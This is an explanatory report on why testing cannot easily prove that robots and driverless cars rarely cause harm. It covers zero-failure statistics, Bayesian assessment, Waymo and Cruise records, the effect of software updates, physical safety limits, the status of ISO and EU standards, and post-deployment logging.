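Engineers of aircraft and railway software faced the problem of measuring very rare failures decades ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before its first failure. If 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

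They also examined two ways around this problem. One is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. The other is to run tests faster than real time. For a slow system that handles one input a minute, testing at 1,000 times normal speed would still take 42 years to find the last bug. Tests of a kitchen robot are harder to speed up than tests of software, because nobody can speed up the fall of a real plate.

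Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that the next $t$ hours are also clean is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After robots have run for 300,000 hours without a failure, the chance that they will run another 300,000 without one is only 50%. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would run that many hours in under six weeks.

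Debugging also brings diminishing returns because it first removes the faults that show up most often. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. They argue that a better statistical model wouldn't help because the test contains too little information. They add that nobody could use a program's measured reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment is.

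Butler and Finelli would call one event in 100,000 hours moderate reliability, and testing can demonstrate that rate with a large fleet and enough money. Both papers are about much lower rates. Their argument applies fully when a maker wants to put millions of robots in homes, or when the harm is a death.

### Adding what engineers already know

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If self-driving cars had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same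 hundred cars. Injuries and crashes are common enough that a few million miles could be sufficient. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety with respect to deaths before the cars go on sale.

However, this calculation ignores everything engineers know about the car before it reaches the road. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge, but they normally need a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, and nobody can justify one in detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes a conservative version that needs much less information. The assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal $\epsilon$. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

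For a clean record, the worst case is that the rate is exactly $\epsilon$ with probability $\theta$ and otherwise only just above the acceptable limit $p$, where it is hardest to detect. After $n$ clean miles, the assessor's confidence that the rate is acceptable is at least

$$C=\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ at the death rate for human drivers and the goal, $\epsilon$, at a hundredth of that. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets the goal then needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

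The same formula works for robots. In this constructed example, the limit is one event in 100,000 hours and the goal is one in 10 million:

| Prior confidence that the robot meets the goal | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 75,000 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 10% | 519,000 |

The plain zero-failure bound of 300,000 hours is therefore about right for someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot is a hundred times safer than it needs to be, which is already quite an optimistic view of a new robot.

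The method's main weakness is that the maker must justify the 90% confidence it assumes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A maker might instead rely on its record with earlier products. If it started with no opinion, represented by a Beta(1, 1) prior, it would need eight earlier robots that all met the goal to justify 90%. Confirming that they did would take tens of millions of hours without a harmful failure for each robot. A well-verified emergency stop is a more realistic source of confidence, as long as stopping is safe for that robot.

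Zhao and colleagues also assume that the failure rate stays constant and that each mile is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of scattered ones. Zhao and colleagues' method also requires many more miles after a death. In one of their examples, with a stricter limit and a single death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start.

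Poor records can undermine any of these calculations. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either lets a car proceed or intervenes. If a log records only "four failures", these might be four needless stops or four missed dangers. The paper shows that even cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A robot's log should likewise distinguish harmless failures, such as dropping a spoon, from harmful ones, such as hitting someone's hand.

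### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless taxis now have the best safety data of any robot that moves among the public. Waymo, the largest source of those data, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

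Other comparisons also favour Waymo's cars over human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars. Kusano and colleagues (2025) sorted crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's safety research has been peer reviewed, but that analysts note the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

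Waymo's cars have driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock estimated were needed. But Kalra and Paddock assumed that no deaths would occur over those miles and that the car would never change, and Waymo's cars drove most of their miles after they had started carrying the public.

How much safer Waymo's cars look than human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. The cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than would be expected of human drivers on the same city streets, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. Waymo would look barely better than people against Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. But the national figure includes motorways, where people cover many miles with few crashes, so drivers on the same city streets are the fairer comparison.

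Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers has been stable as the company has grown. It was 80% over the first 7.1 million miles, and Waymo (2026), which included Atlanta for the first time, reported 82% for the period to March. But this average would barely change if there were a problem in a sixth city. If the new city contributed 2% of the miles and the cars there did no better than human drivers, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 80%. A regulator there should therefore ask for separate results from each earlier city, particularly from the first few months in each.

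Evidence about injury crashes can accumulate quickly in a new city. If human drivers there have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, the cars would have to drive about 800,000 miles without one to show that they do better. Showing the same for deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles in that city. None of the five cities has long snowy winters, so their results are weak evidence about a city that has them.

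### A crash that five million miles had not revealed

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. In its recall report, Cruise told the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision from the side, so it moved the car out of traffic when it should have kept it still. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later, and Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles.

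The car pulled over after the crash, which is usually sensible but in this case caused harm. Cruise estimated that a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a human driver. At those rates, they had a 61% to 95% chance of driving that far without such a crash, so the earlier miles were little evidence that the fault didn't exist.

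### How a change weakens the record

Cruise fixed its software, but a fix creates a new version that nobody has driven for five million miles. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount. They think the only way to become confident that a fix has added no new fault is to run the software for a long time without one appearing.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old record survives a change. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. The maker then updates the software or moves the car to another city. The number of new clean miles needed depends on how confident the assessor is that the change has not made the car less safe:

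| Confidence that the change did no harm | New clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one adds 19 million miles to the testing it needs. If the assessor is only 80% confident of this, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This seemingly absurd result occurs because the assessor had a 90% prior belief in the old version but has only the weaker belief that the new one is no worse.

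*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a related method to a car that stays in one city with the same software while winter turns to summer. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, yet 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. This change is favourable, because summer has fewer dangerous conditions. There is no such argument for a robot that moves from a tidy flat to a house with stairs and toddlers. The method does not yet cover software updates.

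Some testers restart the count after a failure and a fix. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes an earlier result that it is more conservative to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. For a target of one failure in 100,000 hours, keeping the record requires 474,000 hours in total. If the failure came after 50,000 hours, 424,000 remain, compared with 300,000 for a fresh start. If it came after 250,000 hours, only 224,000 remain, so the fresh start is longer. A cautious tester can require whichever is longer.

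A new body can introduce harms that the old one couldn't cause. The California company Dexmate builds robots on wheeled bases with the heavy parts at the bottom, and its co-founder told Mint that they will not fall. If a maker moved the software from a robot like that to one with legs, the old record would contain no evidence about falling, no matter how many hours the wheeled robot had run without failure. Retraining also produces a new robot configuration, as it did in the Erlangen packaging task, though the change is less visible.

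### Why finding hazards doesn't give their frequency

Because dangerous events are rare in ordinary use, testers often look for them deliberately. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for. They also found several unsafe situations that nobody had known about. They estimated a rate of about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, so Waymo's good record evidently doesn't apply to driverless cars in general.

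Like Kelo's exploratory sessions, a search for failures gives a list of hazards but not how often they cause harm. In a hypothetical example, a tester has a dummy hand reach into a kitchen robot's path 200 times, and the robot hits it 30 times. The maker should fix this serious hazard regardless of its frequency. If people reach into the robot's path once in 1,000 hours, the robot will hit someone about once in 6,700 hours. If they do so once in 100,000 hours, it will hit someone about once in 670,000 hours. The test result is the same in both cases, and the maker can find out how often people reach into the robot's path only by observing real kitchens.

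In importance sampling, testers run dangerous situations more often than they occur in practice and then give each one less weight in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad note that such approaches typically need a validated model or very detailed data. Any situation missing from the model, such as a pedestrian under the car, also gets a weight of zero.

### Humanoids and household robots

Nothing comparable to the data on cars appears to exist for humanoids or household robots:

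| | Driverless cars | Humanoid and household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Over 270 million miles for one company | No known public total of hours near people |
| Injuries | Crash reports to US regulators; insurance claims | Makers say they know of no serious injuries from humanoids |
| Human benchmark | Crash rates on the same cities' streets | No agreed injury rate for the same chores |

The makers' statement, reported by Mint, that there have been no serious injuries is reassuring only if the robots have spent a long time close to people. Agility's humanoids at a car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage, which is a sensible precaution, but their hours there are no evidence of how they would behave beside a person. The statement also does not rule out harmful contact, since Mint mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China.

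Even large totals from commercial robots can represent few hours of operation. At its intended speed, Amazon's stowing robot would have needed only about 1,700 hours to put away its 500,000 items. If nobody was hurt, the zero-failure bound shows only that the robot injures someone less than about once in 560 hours. A household robot working two hours a day would reach 560 hours in nine months. Amazon's robot is probably far safer than that, but the reason is how Amazon designed the robot and its workplace, and a family's kitchen would not be designed that way.

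## Deciding on release and monitoring the robot afterwards

Someone eventually has to decide whether the robot may start work, even though testing can't rule out rare injuries. This approver might be a hospital's safety manager, a regulator or a parent. It helps to ask the maker for an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a safety claim and states what each step assumes. Here is part of a constructed case for the claim that the dishwasher robot will not seriously injure anyone in a particular kitchen:

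| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could undermine it here |
|---|---|---|
| The arm can't press hard enough to injure | Force measurements on this robot | The arm is holding a knife |
| The arm stops before it reaches a person | Timed stops with people approaching from all sides | A toddler is hidden behind the dishwasher door |
| The robot stays within the tested conditions | Site description and local trials | Someone moves the robot to another room |
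| Someone will notice if it gets worse | A log, and a named person who reads it | The family stops reporting problems |

The approver should spend most of the time on the last column. Writing the argument down also lets people outside the company look for flaws in it. For example, they might notice that Cruise's practice of pulling over after a collision, though it sounds sensible, could injure a person under the car.

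UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products first published in 2020, requires makers to write such a case. It lists topics the argument must address but sets no pass mark, so two approvers could reasonably reach different decisions about the same robot.

### Limits that hold whatever the policy does

It is often easier to limit what a robot can do than to predict what its policy will do in a new kitchen. The energy of a moving arm, for example, depends on its effective mass $m$ and speed $v$:

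$$E=\tfrac12 mv^2.$$

If the motors can't exceed a set speed, the energy of an impact has an upper limit, even if the policy mistakes a person for a plate. The cost is that the robot works more slowly. In this constructed example, the arm has an effective mass of 4 kg, and loading the dishwasher takes 150 metres of arm movement plus three minutes of gripping and releasing:

| Speed limit | Maximum impact energy | Time to load the dishwasher |
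|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 2 joules | 5.5 minutes |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 joules | 8 minutes |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.125 joules | 13 minutes |

The slowest setting would make the robot gentler but too slow to meet the maker's ten-minute claim. The company Cobot has accepted this kind of trade-off. Its founder told Mint that its wheeled robots move at walking speed and have a weak grip. A fence reduces a robot's usefulness more, because it rules out any job beside a person.

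Each limit covers only the harm it was designed for. A cap on force and speed doesn't help if the robot spills boiling water, and cutting the power doesn't make a two-legged robot safe.

Other limits depend on what is happening around the robot. A control barrier function, for instance, is a rule that restricts movement more tightly as the robot gets closer to danger. If $d$ is the distance to a person and $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance allowed, the rule can be

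$$\text{approach speed}\le\alpha\,(d-d_{\min}).$$

With $\alpha$ at 2 per second and a minimum distance of 20 cm, the arm may approach a person at up to 1.6 m/s from a metre away, at up to 0.2 m/s from 30 cm away, and not at all at 20 cm. This limit keeps the arm at least 20 cm from someone who stands still. If the person walks towards the robot, the arm has to back away. The rule fails if the sensors don't detect the person.

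ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) recommends placing such safety monitors outside the robot's neural network. To see why, let $r$ be the rate at which the policy commands dangerous movements, and $q$ the probability that the monitor fails to stop one. The rate of harm is then $rq$. Suppose that at the tested sites the policy commands a dangerous movement once in 100 hours and the monitor misses one in 100,000, so the robot causes harm once in 10 million hours. If $r$ is a hundred times higher in a new kitchen and $q$ is unchanged, the robot still causes harm only once in 100,000 hours. Harm can therefore remain rare even if the approver has greatly underestimated $r$.

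This works only if $q$ stays low at the new site. If the policy and the protective function share a camera, steam on the lens could make the policy behave badly and at the same time keep the protective function from detecting the danger. Nvidia's new safety system for humanoids runs separate safety and control software, but an executive told Mint that the two need to communicate often. Frequent communication could prevent needless stops, but it also means the maker has to prove more to show that the two are independent.

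### Releasing a few robots first

A staged release limits how many people a fault can affect before anyone finds it. In Singapore's Punggol district, driverless shuttles carry safety operators until the vehicles meet the country's technical standards.

Releasing a few robots first protects well against common faults but poorly against rare ones. A hypothetical maker could put ten robots in homes for 90 days or release 10,000 at once. If each robot works two hours a day, the small release gives 1,800 hours of use in that time and the large one gives 1.8 million. If a fault hurts someone once in 1,000 hours, the small release has an 83% chance of revealing it, with about two injuries expected. The large release would cause about 1,800 injuries over the same period if nobody intervened. If the fault hurts someone only once in 100,000 hours, the small release has less than a 2% chance of revealing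 it, and the large one would cause about 18 injuries.

The maker should decide in advance what result will allow the next stage. It also has to log what the supervisors prevented. If a supervisor grabbed the robot's arm four times in the first stage, a record of no injuries is weak evidence of what would happen without a supervisor.

### What current standards cover

An approver can also ask whether the robot complies with published standards. These mostly concern safety, and each applies to certain robots in certain places:

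| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their integration into workplaces | Risks from robots that travel | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal-care robots; the revision covers service robots more broadly | Industrial and medical robots | 2014 edition; revision listed as unpublished in April 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that need active control to stay upright | Homes and public places | Committee draft in June 2026 |
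| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | A pass mark | First published in 2020 |

According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, which the British standards body BSI posted, neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fully covers a balancing robot in a factory. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial sites.

The safety standard ISO 25785-1 is still a draft under consultation, according to ISO's official listing (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), so a maker that claims compliance today can only mean compliance with the draft. *We know how to build smarter robots* (Kolhar, 2026), written by a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI, states that the standard was published in May 2025. That is probably a confusion with the date ISO approved the work. ZDNet Korea (2026) quotes Carole Franklin,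 who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, as saying that ISO gave this approval in May 2025 and aims to publish around May 2028. Mint also reports mid-2028.

The status of the ISO 13482 revision is also unclear. Kolhar describes the standard as updated in 2025, but the catalogue entry for CEN and ISO's *Robotics* (2024) lists the revision as "Not Published". An approver should ask which edition any certificate refers to and check it with ISO.

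Even once it is published, ISO 25785-1 won't cover a two-legged robot in a family's kitchen, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also leaves the integration of a robot into a particular application to a second part. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore argue that even the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 mainly addresses pre-programmed robots and doesn't account for vision-language-action models that makers keep updating.

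None of these standards gives an approver a success rate for a new site, and NIST's planned standard on testing AI systems won't either. Its 2025 outline proposes a general framework and avoids prescribing methods because they are changing too quickly. NIST intends to pass its draft to a US committee, which may propose it for international development. According to the outline, evaluation results are valid only for a time, because both the system and its surroundings can change.

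### The European dates

The European Union changed its rules for robots in July 2026, so older summaries, including the one in the Singapore white paper, give the wrong date for parts of the AI Act. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
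| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products; equivalent requirements for machinery, under the Machinery Regulation |

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains the last row. The amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules so that manufacturers don't have to pass two overlapping assessments. The European Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

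Most robots may never face these extra requirements, which apply only if a machine meets two conditions, according to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). The AI must perform a safety function or be able to endanger people if it fails, and the machine must belong to a category for which the Regulation provides third-party assessment. The government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

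According to the law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function will need approval from an independent assessor. But the categories it describes refer to "self-evolving behaviour", which fits a robot that keeps learning during use better than one whose neural network stays fixed after training. A maker could probably avoid the question of whether a fixed network is covered by using conventional sensors and circuits for the safety functions. That would be good for safety, but it could also mean that no outsider examines the learned policy.

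Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to taking machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope, because workers can die if a protective AI system fails. EUROGIP points out that the general safety requirements for machines still apply in the meantime. The rules for AI in other regulated products also don't apply until August 2028, so the change causes no extra delay if the Commission meets its deadline. Weak duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents would be a bigger problem than delay, because those duties would produce evidence about robots in use.

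### Three proposals and their costs

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, want governments to require testing and certification before release. Each robot would have a "model card" that describes its training data, its results on safety benchmarks and the places it was designed for. Regulators could then forbid its use elsewhere. Requirements would depend on the risk, so a toy would face lighter tests than a driverless limousine.

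A white paper from ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore proposes using standards to certify a robot for a particular kind of place, such as a hospital ward, and checking it throughout its life. This fits the evidence on generalisation better than a single certificate for all uses, but wards differ too. A certificate based on one ward would have the same problem as a one-off test, because it would not show how the robot behaves in other wards. The white paper also states that the accuracy of policies often falls from 95% in a laboratory to 60% in the field. It gives no source for these figures, so an approver shouldn't use them as a standard correction to laboratory results.

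Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, proposes a way to measure whether the whole system is ready, including the site and the people who work there. Good task performance can't make up for a failure in safety, security, governance, handling of updates or awareness of the site's limits. In its simplest form, with scores $s$, thresholds $\theta$ and weights $w$, the rule is

$$\Psi=\prod_{g\,\in\,\text{critical}} \mathbf 1[s_g\ge\theta_g]\;\times\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other}} w_j s_j.$$

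If any critical score falls below its threshold, the result is zero. Without such thresholds, Kolhar notes, a common method of risk analysis that multiplies scores for a failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection can give a catastrophic failure (10 × 1 × 1) the same priority as a trivial one (1 × 1 × 10).

Ando acknowledges that nobody has yet shown on a large scale that these scores predict how robots perform in use, and that the thresholds will differ between fields. This is a strong reason not to write the formula into law, but his more modest proposal is ready to use. He asks researchers to publish, with each robot study, a card listing what they measured and what they did not, such as performance at a second site.

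The same objection applies to mandatory certification. Perlo and colleagues themselves say that few reliable benchmarks exist for such robots and that it is unrealistic to expect existing consumer-safety laboratories to do the work. A compulsory test written now could write a poor benchmark into law and encourage makers to train robots to pass it. Perlo and colleagues also consider whether market pressure could make robots safer without regulation, but they expect the rush to sell products to work against this.

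Cost is also a problem, especially for small companies. At the invented prices used earlier, £600 to set up in a kitchen and £10 a trial, a local test of 29 trials costs £890. That may be acceptable once, but repeating the test for monthly policy updates would cost £10,680 a year for each home. For comparison, Kolhar says that a humanoid now sells for as little as $14,000. Regulators could keep costs down by requiring full tests of protective limits, which makers can often leave unchanged when they update the policy, and by testing updates in a random sample of homes.

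### Watching the robot at work

After installation, the log should record the conditions and result of each attempt, every intervention by a person, and every near miss. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore treat near misses and unplanned contact as early warnings that should prompt a review. Kolhar recommends reviewing every intervention as a sign of where the policy is weak.

Interventions are easy to overlook because the people who make them get used to them. Ando describes robots that have few collisions but depend on an engineer who keeps restarting them, or an operator who rewrites instructions after each misunderstanding. If that person is away, the success rate may fall even though the robots haven't changed.

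A log of interventions is useful only if the robot's maker has a rule for acting on it. In a hypothetical example, a household robot needs four interventions per 100 hours when it starts work, and the maker investigates any 100-hour period with ten or more. If interventions are independent and the rate stays at four, about 0.8% of periods will trigger an investigation by chance. If the rate doubles, each period has a 28% chance of triggering one, so detection takes about 350 hours on average, or almost six months at two hours of use a day.

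Combining the logs of 100 such homes would reveal within about two days if the rate had doubled in all of them. But if it doubled in only one home, the combined rate would rise from 4 to just 4.04. The maker therefore needs to monitor the whole fleet for faults in an update and each home for problems specific to it.

The robot can also check whether its surroundings are unfamiliar, for example by comparing camera images with those from training. Suppose 1% of attempts take place in unfamiliar conditions, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Then only about one warning in six is correct. A robot that stops at every warning will annoy people, and they may start to override it. The robot could instead slow down at the first warning and ask for help if the warnings continue.

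Some changes don't show up in camera images. Ando gives the example of a hospital delivery robot that is still inside its mapped area but can no longer do its job because the lifts are overloaded. The log therefore needs to include network delays, waiting times and changes in how staff work.

### When to test again

The maker and the site should agree before release on which changes will trigger a new test. For the kitchen robot, the rules might look like this:

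| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New policy, prompt or map | Past failures, a new sample of ordinary tasks, and any protective function that the change could affect |
| Replaced or moved camera or gripper | Calibration and a short local test |
| New objects, furniture or people | Trials with the new conditions |
| Changed protective function | Every protective test, before anyone works near the robot |
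| Move to another home | The site description, forecast and full local test |

Retesting the robot in situations where it failed before won't reveal new faults, and even 30 ordinary trials have a 21% chance of missing a fault that affects one attempt in 20. The maker should therefore send an update to a few robots first and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

Responsibility becomes less clear when another company retrains the policy. The amended AI Act requires the original provider of a high-risk system to tell the new provider about known limitations and failures and to help with testing, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). But the article containing this duty isn't on the UK memorandum's list of articles the Commission must carry over to machinery. A factory that adapts someone else's policy should therefore put the same duty in its contract with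 the original provider.

### A record that sites could share

Each site's log is evidence about one site. If many sites kept the same records, researchers could compare them and find out what makes robots fail. The record needs five parts:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model, individual robot, software version, sensors and protective limits |
| Site description | Measured conditions, typical tasks and who is nearby |
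| Exposure | Hours of operation, hours with people in reach, and number of attempts |
| Failures | Failed tasks, interventions, near misses and injuries, with the definitions used |
| Changes | What changed, when, and what the site tested afterwards |

The ASTM forms already cover much of the first two parts. Exposure matters because failure counts mean little without it. In a constructed example, three sites report these results:

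| Site | Hours | Interventions | Per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, level floor | 500 | 5 | 1.0 |
| B, level floor | 400 | 6 | 1.5 |
| C, sloping floor | 300 | 24 | 8.0 |

The slope at site C may be the cause, but the three sites also differ in many other ways. With a hundred sites, researchers could separate the effect of the slope from the effects of lighting or staff. The record should also include sites that stopped using the robot.

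Researchers could also find out whether tests before release predict anything about later use. Ando suggests a statistical model for this. If site $i$ ran the robot for $t_i$ hours and $s_i$ is its score in a test before release, the expected number of interventions is

$$E[Y_i]=t_i\,e^{\beta_0+\beta_1 s_i}.$$

If $\beta_1$ were −2, a site where the robot succeeded in nine of ten local trials would need about 45% fewer interventions per hour than one where it succeeded in six. If $\beta_1$ were close to zero, the local test would not help predict interventions, and testers should replace it.

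Privacy is one obstacle to such a record, because a household robot's cameras film the family. Researchers need video to investigate an accident, but the shared record could consist mostly of counts and measurements. A*STAR, Singapore's research agency, has a system that trains models at each site and shares only the learned parameters. This protects the raw data, but nobody can tell from the parameters how often a robot hit someone. Kolhar also warns that such parameters can leak information about the sites they came from.

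Sites also need a clear rule on how long to keep recordings. Perlo and colleagues describe the EU's rules as contradictory, because the Machinery Regulation requires safety data to be kept for a year and the AI Act requires at least six months. Keeping the data for a year would satisfy both but would reduce privacy somewhat.

Companies also have reasons to keep failure logs secret, because a log can expose a customer's processes, its factory layout and the robot's weaknesses. An independent body could collect the logs and publish failure rates by type of site, but it would have to give approvers more detail than the pooled results NIST plans to publish from its humanoid benchmark.

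Liability may be the hardest obstacle, since a careful record of a near miss could later help someone sue the company that made it. It is often unclear who would pay. Perlo and colleagues ask whether the original manufacturer is still at fault when a robot runs another company's new model. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this by making a named entity responsible while a vehicle drives itself. A similar rule for robots would settle who is responsible for an injury, but companies might still avoid recording near misses unless the law required it or limited how courts could use the records.

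Europe's future reporting duty will help only in part, because it will cover only serious incidents involving the few machines that count as high-risk. Nobody will be able to calculate an incident rate from those reports unless makers also have to report how many hours their robots worked.
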